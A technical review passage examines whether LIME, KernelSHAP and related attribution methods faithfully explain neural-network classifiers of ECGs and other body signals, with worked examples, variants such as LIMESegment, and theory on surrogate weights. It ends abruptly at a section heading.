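# Whether LIME and similar explanations are faithful enough to support trust in neural networks that read ECGs and other body signals

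## ECG classifiers, explanations and what faithful means

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME, is a method for explaining a machine-learning classifier one prediction at a time. Researchers apply it, along with several rival methods, to neural networks that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) and other recordings of the body's activity. The result is usually a trace coloured to mark the stretches of signal that counted for or against the network's diagnosis. Papers often present these traces as a reason to trust the network. They justify trust only if they are faithful, meaning roughly that the coloured stretches are the ones the network's output depends on. No explanation of a large network is perfectly faithful, so the practical question is whether LIME and similar methods are faithful enough to justify that trust.

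### The signals

An ECG is a graph of the heart's voltage over time, recorded by electrodes on the skin. Each normal beat produces the same sequence of waves. A small P wave appears as the atria, the upper chambers, activate. The QRS complex, a sharp spike that is usually the tallest part of the trace, follows as the impulse spreads through the thicker ventricles below. The T wave appears as the ventricles recover. *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* (Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues, 2022) gives durations of about 0.08 seconds each for the P wave and the QRS complex, and about 0.16 seconds for the T wave. The line is nearly flat between one T wave and the next P wave. Cardiologists use these shapes and intervals to make diagnoses. For example, a QRS complex longer than 0.12 seconds is one sign of left bundle branch block, a fault in the pathway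 that carries the impulse to the left ventricle.

A standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads, each a view of the same electrical activity from a different direction. The leads overlap a good deal, so erasing a wave from one lead often leaves it visible in others. Standard machines sample each lead 250 to 1,000 times a second, according to the review *Ventricular Depolarization Abnormalities and Their Role in Cardiac Risk Stratification*, and the Holter monitors that patients wear during their daily activities sample at around 200. A ten-second recording of twelve leads at 500 samples a second contains 60,000 numbers, and one QRS complex in one lead takes up about 40 of them.

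Recordings also contain a lot of signal that does not come from the heart, and a network receives it along with the heartbeat. The quality-control software behind *The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram (ECG) Cohort* checks for muscle tremor, a drifting baseline, mains interference and electrode noise.

Researchers use the same kinds of network and explanation on other body signals: the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp; pulse recordings, which use light to track blood volume in the skin; and the electromyogram, which records muscle activity. An EEG has no repeating landmark as clear as the QRS complex, so it is harder to judge whether an explanation has highlighted a sensible part of the signal.

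### What the network computes

Most ECG classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide short filters along the signal. If $x_{c,t}$ is the voltage in lead $c$ at sample $t$, a filter of width $K$ computes

$$h_t = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_{c,k}\,x_{c,t+k}\Big)$$

at every position $t$. Training sets the weights $w_{c,k}$ and the offset $b$. The output $h_t$ is large where the signal resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer runs its own filters over these outputs, and so on, so that later layers respond to longer and more complicated shapes. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, used a fairly typical design: 22 convolutional layers, filters seven samples wide (14 milliseconds of signal in the first layer), and a halving of the time resolution every two layers. A final step turns the last layer's outputs into a probability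 for the diagnosis.

Nobody has to define a P wave for such a network. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels on the training recordings. The network can come to use anything in a recording that improves this fit, which is what makes the method powerful. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews networks that detect a weakly pumping heart, high potassium or anaemia, and one that predicts death within a year from ECGs that physicians had read as normal. Cardiologists who reviewed some of those ECGs again could not reliably find the pattern behind the predictions.

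All the weights can be inspected, but they explain very little. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, consider it impossible to interpret models with millions of parameters one parameter at a time. A single weight feeds into many later sums, and whether it affects the output for a given recording depends on which $\max(0,\cdot)$ steps output zero.

Even a tiny network is hard to understand from its weights. Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, gave three large language models all 2,730 weights of small EEG classifiers as text and asked which of six tasks each classifier performed. The best language model was right 33% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, but it also scored 29% on control networks that had never learned a real task, so it was probably guessing. The language models did much better when they could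 also run a network. Given an ECG classifier with a hidden defect, practice recordings and the ability to test their own signals, two of the three correctly named the defect in all three cases. The two results aren't directly comparable because the networks and questions differed, and weights alone did reveal some crude damage, such as a filter multiplied by 20. Still, changing the input and observing the output is a more promising way to find out what a network depends on, and LIME uses this approach.

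### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. On an ECG, the parts may be single samples or longer windows, in each lead separately or in all of them at once. Most maps in the ECG literature come from four families of method:

- Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as one sample's voltage changes. A plain saliency map shows the size of that slope, $|\partial f/\partial x_{c,t}|$, where $f$ is the network's output. Integrated gradients accumulates slopes along a path from a reference signal, such as a flat line, to the actual recording.
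- Grad-CAM weights the activity in a late convolutional layer by its gradients. Its maps are coarse, because late layers have low time resolution.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, an idea from game theory: the average change in the output when a part is added, taken over combinations of the other parts.
- Local surrogate methods, LIME among them, alter the input many times and fit a simple model to the network's answers. The simple model's weights become the map.

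Wagner and colleagues found in their survey that Grad-CAM was the most popular explanation method for ECGs, followed by saliency maps. Any such map shows little more than a location. Arends and colleagues point out that a highlighted T wave could reflect the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval, which ends where the T wave ends.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Wagner and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use these maps to argue that a network's criteria agree with expert knowledge. But a map can agree with experts without agreeing with the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing networks, give the distinction that most later work uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the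 explanation is to people. An ECG map is plausible if it matches what a cardiologist would expect. A third property, stability, is how little the explanation changes when someone recomputes it or changes the input slightly.

A LIME map can be plausible and stable but still wrong. Suppose a network detects left bundle branch block, and LIME highlights the QRS complexes each time it is run. A cardiologist approves the map because a broad QRS complex is a sign of the condition. However, most of the training recordings with the condition came from one ward, whose machine left faint noise on the flat baseline between beats, and the network's output actually depends on that noise. The map would not reveal the error, but adding the same noise to a healthy person's ECG would, because the diagnosis would change.

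The ward is invented, but a network with this sort of defect is easy to produce. Varam and colleagues did so by adding an artifact to 98% of the training ECGs that showed a heart attack and to 2% of the rest. When the artifact was mains hum, its presence or absence alone could flip 81% of the resulting network's heart-attack calls. Such defects can also arise by accident, without added noise. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes how a classifier for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, might come to depend on heart rate if most of its training examples have a similar rate. Heart rate is determined by the spacing of the beats, so a map that scores individual waves has no obvious way to show it.

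Conversely, a cardiologist might dismiss a relevance map as nonsense when it could accurately show why a network made a mistake. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022) traced some of a network's mistakes to brief noise that received high relevance scores while the network ignored the diagnostic features.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people could judge it only if they already knew how the model reached its output, and then they would not need the explanation. They also warn against measuring faithfulness by whether users perform better with explanations. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to accept the sensible-looking explanations and would make better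 decisions, even though every explanation would be false. Evidence that an explanation helps people is therefore not evidence that it is faithful, or vice versa.

What is left is indirect testing, and each test needs an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature:

1. Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. An explanation that is itself a model, like LIME's surrogate, should then reproduce the network's outputs.
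2. Similar inputs that get similar outputs involve similar reasoning, so their explanations should be similar too. This is the basis for treating instability as a sign of unfaithfulness.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. Deleting the highest-ranked parts should then change the prediction.

They do not claim that all of these assumptions hold, and independence is especially doubtful for ECGs. Arends and colleagues give the example of a raised ST segment, the stretch just after the QRS complex, in leads V2 and V3. It need not indicate disease, but it becomes important for diagnosis when certain changes appear elsewhere in the recording. The field also still lacks a direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes researchers assessing it through proxies, whose conclusions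 can vary with the task and the model.

Stability is easier to measure, because nobody needs to know the correct explanation. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines it through repetition: several LIME runs on the same case, under the same conditions, should give statistically equal results. They may not, since LIME draws its altered inputs at random. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look instead at neighbouring inputs. Writing $e(x)$ for the explanation of input $x$, they search for the largest value of

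$$\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

over inputs $x'$ within a small distance of $x$. A large value means that two nearly identical inputs received very different explanations. In a two-dimensional toy problem, LIME and SHAP were steady when the classifier was linear and varied considerably between neighbours when it was a small neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no universal threshold, and a good score proves little by itself. A program that coloured in every QRS complex without ever running the network would be extremely stable.

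### Trust in a prediction and trust in a model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to support two kinds of trust: trusting a prediction enough to act on it, and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. They offer a single explanation for the first and a representative set of explanations for the second.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, argues for explanations partly because accuracy figures can mislead. It describes a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so the problem could not be detected from the accuracy figure.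 Similarly, if an ECG classifier relied on noise from a hospital ward, testing it on recordings from the same hospital would not reveal the problem. A person who sees such a pattern in an explanation can use ordinary background knowledge to reject the model.

The argument depends on the explanation being right about the model, and Ribeiro and colleagues want explanations that are both faithful and intelligible. They accept that complete faithfulness is often impossible without describing the whole model, so they require local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the input in question.

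More trust is not always better, because the trust may be unwarranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) separates trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and defines trust as warranted if trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a classifier because its screen is well designed. Making the classifier less accurate would not change that trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the classifier is good. Researchers could test for warranted trust by measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. In a clinic, doctors whose trust is warranted would rely on the classifier more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

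Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe two ways that trust in a system can be warranted. The first requires that the user understand the system's true reasoning and that this reasoning match what the user considers sound. In the ward example, the cardiologist knows only that the map matches expectations, not that it shows the network's true reasoning. The cardiologist would approve just as readily if the network got worse, as long as the map still highlighted the QRS complex. And when a network predicts something that no cardiologist can see in an ECG, there may be no expectation for the map to match. The second way is a track record on test cases that resemble future patients. This requires no explanation, so an explanation has to contribute something that good testing would not.

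### How faithful is enough

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever produce a strictly faithful explanation, and ask researchers to work out when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They suggest that the answer may vary between tasks, or even between regions of the input space. The answer also depends on the consequences of a wrong explanation.

An unfaithful explanation does the least harm in debugging, because the developer can test it. If a map highlights baseline noise, the developer can remove the noise, rerun the network and find out whether it mattered. If it didn't, the developer has lost some time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that explanations for debugging should probably include artifacts and other erratic influences, so a map that looks messy to a clinician may be what the developer needs.

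The method has to meet a higher standard in an audit before deployment. The auditor wants to know whether the network depends on anything it shouldn't, and missing such a dependence is the more serious mistake. A hundred maps that all highlight sensible waves are reassuring only if the method would have exposed a shortcut. Wagner and colleagues aggregate maps over many beats and patients, which should reduce random scatter but would not correct for a method that favours tall spikes regardless of the network.

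Acting on one patient's result is the hardest case. The clinician has a single map, which must be faithful for that recording, and usually has no time to test it by altering the signal. To help, the map must also look different when the network is wrong, and the clinician must be able to notice the difference. Shaulian and colleagues would treat such maps as a source of hypotheses, and suggest that external validation, calibration and performance in subgroups may matter more for deployment than a convincing map. Wagner and colleagues leave this use out of their analysis because, they say, only user studies with cardiologists can assess it.

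## How LIME explains one classified signal

LIME explains a classification using only the network's inputs and outputs. It sends the network many altered copies of one signal, records the outputs, and fits a linear model that predicts each output from which parts of the signal were left unchanged. This linear model is called the local surrogate, and its weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues designed the procedure for words in a document and patches of an image. A heartbeat isn't already divided into parts, and any part that is removed has to be replaced with something else. Applying LIME to an ECG therefore requires several choices that the original paper does not settle.

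### The algorithm

Neves, Folgado and colleagues, in *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs*, used LIME on a network that separates ectopic beats, which start outside the heart's usual pacemaker, from all others. Their recordings come from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a public collection of two-lead ECGs from 47 people. Each input is a single beat: 0.6 seconds of signal, or 216 voltages, centred on the tip of the QRS complex. LIME explains one prediction as follows:

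1. Cut the signal $x$ into $d$ windows. Neves and colleagues used nine windows of 24 samples, about 0.07 seconds each.
2. Draw a random mask $z'$, a list of $d$ ones and zeros. A one keeps a window and a zero removes it. The mask for the original signal is all ones.
3. Build the altered signal $z$ by writing a replacement value, such as zero, over every window that the mask removes.
4. Run the network on the altered signal and record $f(z)$, the probability of the class in question.
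5. Give the altered signal a weight, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times (1,000 in this case). Then fit a linear model $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$ to the recorded outputs, so that the signals with large weights count most.
7. Colour each window of the original trace according to its weight $w_i$.

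There are several ways to measure the distance in step 5. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, gives the standard one as the Euclidean distance between the mask and a row of ones, so $D^2$ is the number of windows removed. With $\sigma = 2$, a signal with one window removed gets a weight of 0.78, one with four removed gets 0.37, and one with all nine removed gets 0.11.

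Step 6 is a minimisation problem. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of $x$ as

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\Big[\,\sum_{j=1}^{N}\pi_x\big(z^{(j)}\big)\,\Big(f\big(z^{(j)}\big)-g\big({z'}^{(j)}\big)\Big)^2+\Omega(g)\Big].$$

Here $G$ is the set of surrogates that LIME can choose from, in this case all linear functions of the mask. The bracketed $j$ indexes the altered signals and their masks from 1 to $N$. The difference $f(z)-g(z')$ is the surrogate's error on one altered signal. Squaring it gives large errors disproportionate influence, and $\pi_x(z)$ reduces the influence of errors on signals far from the original. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity, because a reader can't make sense of an explanation with hundreds of weights.

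Versions of LIME use different penalties. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to infinity if more than $K$ weights are non-zero. Solving that exactly is impractical, so they pick $K$ parts with the lasso, a regression that penalises $\sum_i|w_i|$, and then refit their weights by least squares. Neves and colleagues use the lasso weights directly. The lasso sets weak weights to exactly zero and shrinks the rest. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) formulates LIME with a ridge penalty, $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$, which shrinks every weight but rarely removes one. The same recorded outputs could therefore produce a trace with two coloured windows under one penalty and nine under another.

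In the surrogate, keeping a window with a positive weight raises the probability of the class, and keeping one with a negative weight lowers it. All 24 samples in a window share one weight, so the map cannot show detail finer than a window. LIME also explains each class separately. Neves and colleagues point out that when a network distinguishes several kinds of beat, a window with a negative weight counts towards all the other kinds together, so the map does not show which of them the window supports.

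### A beat with three windows

A small example illustrates what the weights can fail to show. In it, a beat has only three windows, which contain the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave. For some diagnosis, the network outputs 0.9 if the P wave and the QRS complex are both present and 0.1 otherwise, regardless of the T wave. Three windows allow only eight masks, so LIME can try them all. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example gives all eight resulting signals the same weight and omits the penalty.

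In this balanced case, each surrogate weight is the network's average output when a segment is kept minus its average output when that segment is removed. Over the four masks that keep the P wave, the network outputs 0.9 twice and 0.1 twice, an average of 0.5. Over the four that remove it, the average is 0.1. The P wave's weight is therefore 0.4. The QRS complex also gets 0.4, and the T wave gets 0. The average output over all eight masks is 0.3, so the surrogate needs an intercept of −0.1 to match it.

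| Windows kept (with or without T) | Network's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| P and QRS | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| P only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| QRS only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The surrogate is off by 0.2 in every row, and in the last row it predicts a negative probability. Its squared errors add up to 0.32. Those of a model that always predicted the average would add up to 0.96, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.32/0.96 = 0.67$.

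The map correctly shows that the T wave doesn't matter, but it understates the effect of the P wave. Removing the P wave alone lowers the classifier's output by 0.8, while the surrogate estimates a drop of 0.4. The map also doesn't show that neither window affects the output without the other. A cardiologist would probably read it as two separate pieces of evidence of equal strength.

Quite different networks can produce the same three weights. Suppose a second network starts at 0.1 and adds 0.4 for each of the two waves it finds, and a third outputs 0.9 if it finds at least one of them and 0.1 otherwise. The same calculation gives:

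| Network | Weights (P, QRS, T) | $R^2$ | Real cost of removing P alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both waves | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Adds 0.4 for each wave | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Needs either wave | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The coloured traces would be identical for all three networks. $R^2$ distinguishes the network that adds the evidence from the two waves, but it doesn't separate the network that needs both waves from the one that needs either. The "either" pattern seems likely in a standard ECG, because the twelve leads record overlapping information.

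The settings left out of the example would change the result. If the penalty allowed only one coloured window, LIME would show either the P wave or the QRS complex, depending on which masks were randomly sampled. The choice of $\sigma$ also matters, because a kernel that put nearly all the weight on signals with one window missing would push both windows' weights towards 0.8.

### The LIME authors' own caveats

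Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the original paper that the presence or absence of parts cannot express some model behaviour. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so no single patch explains the label. In an ECG, heart rate, the regularity of the rhythm and the length of the interval between two waves pose the same problem. A network might detect atrial fibrillation from the uneven spacing of the beats. Blanking out a QRS complex would change that spacing and might well change the output, but LIME would assign the resulting weight to the complex rather than to the spacing. LIME always returns a coloured trace, even when windows are poorly suited to describing what the network does.

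They also warned that if a network is highly non-linear even close to the original signal, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The network that needs both waves is a small example. The weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0 are already the best linear fit to the eight equally weighted masks, so drawing more samples would not help.

As a safeguard, "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, suggests estimating how well the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs on the altered signals and showing the user the result. The same estimate could guide the choice of a different kind of surrogate, which the paper leaves for later work. A decision tree, for instance, would reproduce the three-window network exactly with two yes-or-no questions. Changing the surrogate would not solve the sepia problem, because any surrogate would work from the same masks.

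### Single samples, fixed windows or waves

In a long signal, each part has to be a group of neighbouring time points. LIME and SHAP assume that altering a relevant part will noticeably change a well-trained model's performance, and *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023), a paper on predicting failures in machinery, explains that a single time point is too small a part to do this. Neves (2020), in *Opening the black-box of artificial intelligence predictions on clinical decision support systems*, a dissertation on the same heartbeat experiments, adds that scoring every time point takes a lot of computing time and gives people an explanation they may not be able to follow.

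If the windows are very short, removing a random handful rarely changes the prediction, so LIME needs many more altered signals to find out which windows matter. If they are long, one window can cover two waves that a cardiologist would want to score separately. Neves and colleagues chose nine windows and 1,000 altered signals after preliminary experiments. However, nine windows allow only $2^9 = 512$ different masks. With a fixed replacement value, running the network on all 512 would cover every possible altered signal, whereas 1,000 random draws repeat some masks and almost certainly miss others.

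A full hospital recording is much harder to explain with LIME. Cutting its ten seconds into windows of the same length gives about 150 windows, or 1,800 if each of the twelve leads is divided separately. A linear model with 1,800 weights has no unique fit to 1,000 outputs, so the penalty would largely determine the map. Using the same windows for all leads reduces the number to 150, but then the map cannot show which lead mattered.

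A fixed grid also doesn't adjust to where the waves are. In the heartbeat experiments, the middle window covers about 33 milliseconds on either side of the peak. A normal QRS complex lasts about 80 milliseconds in total, so it extends slightly into both neighbouring windows, and the wide complex of a beat that starts in the ventricles extends further. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) object more generally in *TS-MULE* that fixed windows can split a meaningful pattern or be the wrong size for it.

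LIME can instead use parts that mean something to an expert. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) applied LIME to the recognition of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. One version used segments that linguists had marked in the recordings, and another used equal windows of 70 milliseconds to avoid relying on expert markings. Two variants also masked only segments within a sliding window, which keeps the altered signals closer to the original. LIME could do the same for one beat in a long ECG.

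For an ECG, the obvious segments for an expert to choose are the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave. They would make the map easy to read. Software can locate them in a normal beat, but it has more trouble with the abnormal recordings that most need explaining. In atrial fibrillation there is no P wave, and its absence is part of the diagnosis. An explanation that scores only the waves present cannot assign a score to that absence.

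### What to put in the gap

Most networks do not accept an input with missing values, as Neves notes, so removing a window always means replacing it. Neves and colleagues compared three replacements. If $W$ is the original content of the window, they are:

- **Zero.** Every sample in the window becomes 0.
- **Mean.** Every sample becomes the average level of that window across the training beats, which produces a flat line at a typical height.
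- **Noise.** The window becomes $W + \theta\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets its strength.

Neves scaled the recordings to lie between −1 and 1, so zero is the middle of the scale, which may not be the heart's resting baseline. The noise version leaves the original wave in place and adds noise to it, so if $\theta$ is small, the network may still recognise the wave. A low weight could then mean that the wave is unimportant, or only that the noise was too weak to hide it.

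Other researchers have filled the gap with a straight line between its two ends, or with a piece of another recording. Each option changes what the weight measures. For example, if a network detects left bundle branch block and the patient has a broad QRS complex, filling the gap with a flat line makes the weight reflect the difference between the broad complex and no complex at all. Filling it with a healthy person's complex makes the weight reflect the difference between the broad complex and a normal one, which is closer to what a cardiologist wants to know. Neither replacement is correct in general, but a map is hard to interpret without a caption naming the replacement used.

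A flat gap with a sudden step at each end is also unlike the signals the network was trained on, and the step itself may change the output. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* addresses this by training a generative model to fill the gap with signal that resembles the training data. Its method then searches for the smallest set of critical parts instead of fitting a linear surrogate. The generative model makes the altered signals more realistic, but its own errors could affect the explanation.

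Off-the-shelf software leaves many of these choices to the user. In DIANNA, an open-source explanation package, they include the number of slices, the number of altered signals, the masking method (mean or noise) and the distance measure (cosine or Euclidean), according to its *Source code for lime_timeseries*. Two people using the package could get different maps from the same network and the same ECG without either making a mistake.

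### LIMESegment and other adaptations

Knab and colleagues survey more than forty variants of LIME, six of them for time series. Most of the six change how LIME chooses windows, how it fills them, or both.

In TS-MULE, Schlegel and colleagues start with equal windows and add five ways of placing the boundaries according to the data or its position in time. One group of methods uses the matrix profile, which records how much each short stretch of signal differs from its closest match elsewhere in the recording. A sharp change in that difference suggests that one pattern has ended and another has begun, so these methods put a boundary there. Another method divides the signal's vertical range into bands and starts a new window whenever the signal moves into a different band. On an ECG, this would probably leave the flat baseline in long pieces and cut a QRS complex into several short ones.

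They tested these methods on forecasts of air quality and road traffic, using inputs of 24 and 72 time points. Equal windows did well on the short inputs, and one of the matrix-profile methods did better on the long ones. For one of the three networks trained on the traffic data, none of the proposed segmentations seemed to work, possibly because that network was much less accurate. These tests give little reason to prefer one segmentation for ECGs, because they involved no classifiers or body signals and their inputs had fewer time points than a single heartbeat in the MIT-BIH experiments.

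Sivill and Flach (2022) change more of the procedure in *LIMESegment*. They ask what a meaningful part of a time series is, how to alter one realistically, and what it means for two time series to be close. Lecture notes from the University of Würzburg illustrate their answers on a single heartbeat.

To find the windows, LIMESegment slides a short frame along the signal and computes the correlation between every pair of frames. It links each frame to the one it most resembles. If that is the next frame, the two probably belong to the same stretch, and the method joins them. It then compares neighbouring stretches by the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation and merges similar ones until it reaches the number of windows the user has set. The heartbeat in the lecture ends up with four windows of unequal length.

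To fill a removed window, the method breaks the signal into frequencies over time, finds one that persists throughout, and turns it back into a waveform. The altered signal then contains plausible background instead of a flat gap. But if an ECG network has learned to rely on mains hum, like the deliberately flawed classifier that Varam and colleagues built, the hum might itself be the persistent frequency. Every replaced window would still contain it, so replacing windows would barely change the output, and the map would not show that the network relies on hum.

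To measure closeness, LIMESegment compares the signals themselves instead of their masks. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two signals before taking the difference:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(x,z)^2=\min_{\text{alignments}}\;\sum_{(i,j)} d(x_i,z_j),$$

where the sum runs over the pairs of samples that an alignment matches and $d$ measures how far apart two samples are. Under this distance, a wave that arrives slightly early still counts as nearly the same wave. Removing a tall QRS complex also takes the signal further from the original than removing a stretch of flat baseline, whereas the usual distance between masks treats the two as equal. The method finishes with an ordinary ridge fit.

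Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperforms earlier adaptations of LIME on various classification tasks. But according to the lecture, the results depend heavily on the segmentation and sampling, and nobody has analysed the method theoretically.

Two LIME variants for medical signals replace the linear surrogate. B-LIME generates its altered signals by bootstrapping, a form of random resampling, and fits a decision forest. Sig-LIME adds random noise to the windows and fits a random forest, so that the surrogate can represent interactions between windows. A forest could capture the rule that the P wave and the QRS complex count only together. But it has no single signed weight for each window, so the coloured trace has to rely on a further summary of the forest, which may lose the interaction.

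It is hard to tell which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found that about half of the methods they surveyed had no available code, and that authors often compared a new variant only with standard LIME.

### How KernelSHAP changes the weighting

SHAP's best-known general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, is almost the same algorithm. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, keep the masks, the replacement values and the linear surrogate. They remove the penalty, so $\Omega(g)=0$, and replace LIME's exponential weights with

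$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)},$$

where $d$ is the number of windows, $k$ is the number that the mask keeps, and $\binom{d}{k}$ is the number of different masks that keep $k$ windows. They prove that the fitted weights are then the windows' Shapley values. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) points out an equivalent procedure: draw the masks with probabilities proportional to this formula and count them all equally.

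With nine windows, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 0.111 to a mask that removes one window and 0.003 to a mask that removes four. LIME also gives more weight to signals that have lost few windows. But the Shapley formula is symmetric, so a mask that removes eight of the nine also gets 0.111. A beat with almost nothing left therefore counts as much as one with almost everything left, which conflicts with the idea of staying near the original signal.

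The formula gives an infinite weight at $k=0$ and $k=d$. In practice, this means the surrogate must match the network's output exactly on the fully replaced signal and on the untouched one. Lundberg and Lee call the match on the untouched signal local accuracy. They also require consistency, which means that a window's score must not fall if the network changes so that the window's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of which other windows are present. Given a fixed way of replacing windows, only Shapley values satisfy both properties. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's settings as heuristic, and these settings can violate either property.

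In the three-window example, KernelSHAP gives an intercept of 0.1 and weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the network's output for the intact beat, whereas the LIME fit gave 0.7. But when only one of the two waves is missing, the KernelSHAP surrogate outputs 0.5, which is further from the network's output of 0.1 than the LIME fit's 0.3. The error has moved to different masks, and the coloured trace is the same as before. The network that responds to either wave also gets weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so Shapley values do not distinguish it from the network that needs both.

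*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) identifies two key differences between KernelSHAP and the version of LIME for tabular data. The two methods use different weights, and LIME first sorts each numerical value into a bin. Masked windows need no bins, so the remaining differences on an ECG are the weights and the penalty. Neves and colleagues ran both methods on the same nine windows. Their KernelSHAP filled each removed window with average values from a background set of recordings.

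Changing the weighting can change the direction of the scores as well as their size. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, compared the two kernels on decision trees, explaining one input to each tree. On a tree that used 3 of 100 features, the choice of kernel changed the size of the estimated effects. On a denser tree that used all ten of its features, some features appeared to count for the prediction under one kernel and against it under the other.

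## What mathematics shows about surrogate weights

LIME draws its masks at random, so its weights vary a little from run to run. As the number of altered inputs grows, the weights settle on fixed values. Mathematical work on LIME covers what those values are and whether they describe the model correctly. For a signal cut into windows, a short formula gives these values for any classifier.

### The limit of the weights

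Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied LIME for tabular data, where an input is a list of measurements such as age and blood pressure. This version of LIME sorts each measurement into a bin, draws new values at random, and records which of them land in the same bin as the original. The theorem assumes a linear model, Gaussian sampling with the same spread for every feature, bins that hold equal shares of each distribution, and a fit without a penalty. As the number of samples grows, each weight then approaches a constant times the model's partial derivative for that feature, which is how fast the output changes as the feature changes.

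The constant differs between features. It depends on the feature's value, the edges of its bin and the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg tried the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ on inputs with ten features. The two features that the model uses matter equally, but LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. The other eight got weights near zero, as they should. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the weight of $x_2$ vanished, although the model still depended on it as much as before. (Their width, $\nu$, equals $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$.)

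*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, by the same two researchers, drops the assumption of linearity. The model's output only has to be bounded, which is true of any probability. The fit must still have no penalty, and LIME must alter the features independently of one another. With two bins per feature, this is the same regression problem as the one for windows that LIME keeps or removes by the flip of a coin. The paper's formula then simplifies to

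$$w_j=\mathbb{E}_p\big[f(z)\mid z'_j=1\big]-\mathbb{E}_p\big[f(z)\mid z'_j=0\big],\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average output when each of the other windows has probability $p$ of being present. A window's weight is the average drop in the output when that window is removed from a signal already missing some of its other windows at random. The kernel width only determines how many others are missing. With nine windows and $\sigma = 2$, $p$ is 0.56, so on average 3.5 of the other eight are missing. As $\sigma$ grows, $p$ approaches one half and the kernel becomes redundant, because every altered signal counts equally.

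The formula requires the exponential kernel and a distance that counts removed windows. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved a similar theorem for the image version of LIME, which removes patches of a picture and uses a different distance. They also calculated that the number of altered images sufficient to guarantee weights close to their limit grows with the seventh power of the number of patches. By that rule, going from nine windows in a heartbeat to 150 in a full ECG would multiply the number by about 360 million. The guarantee is too cautious to be useful for a long recording, although in practice 1,000 altered images were enough to match the theory for simple shape detectors.

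### How kernel width changes the map

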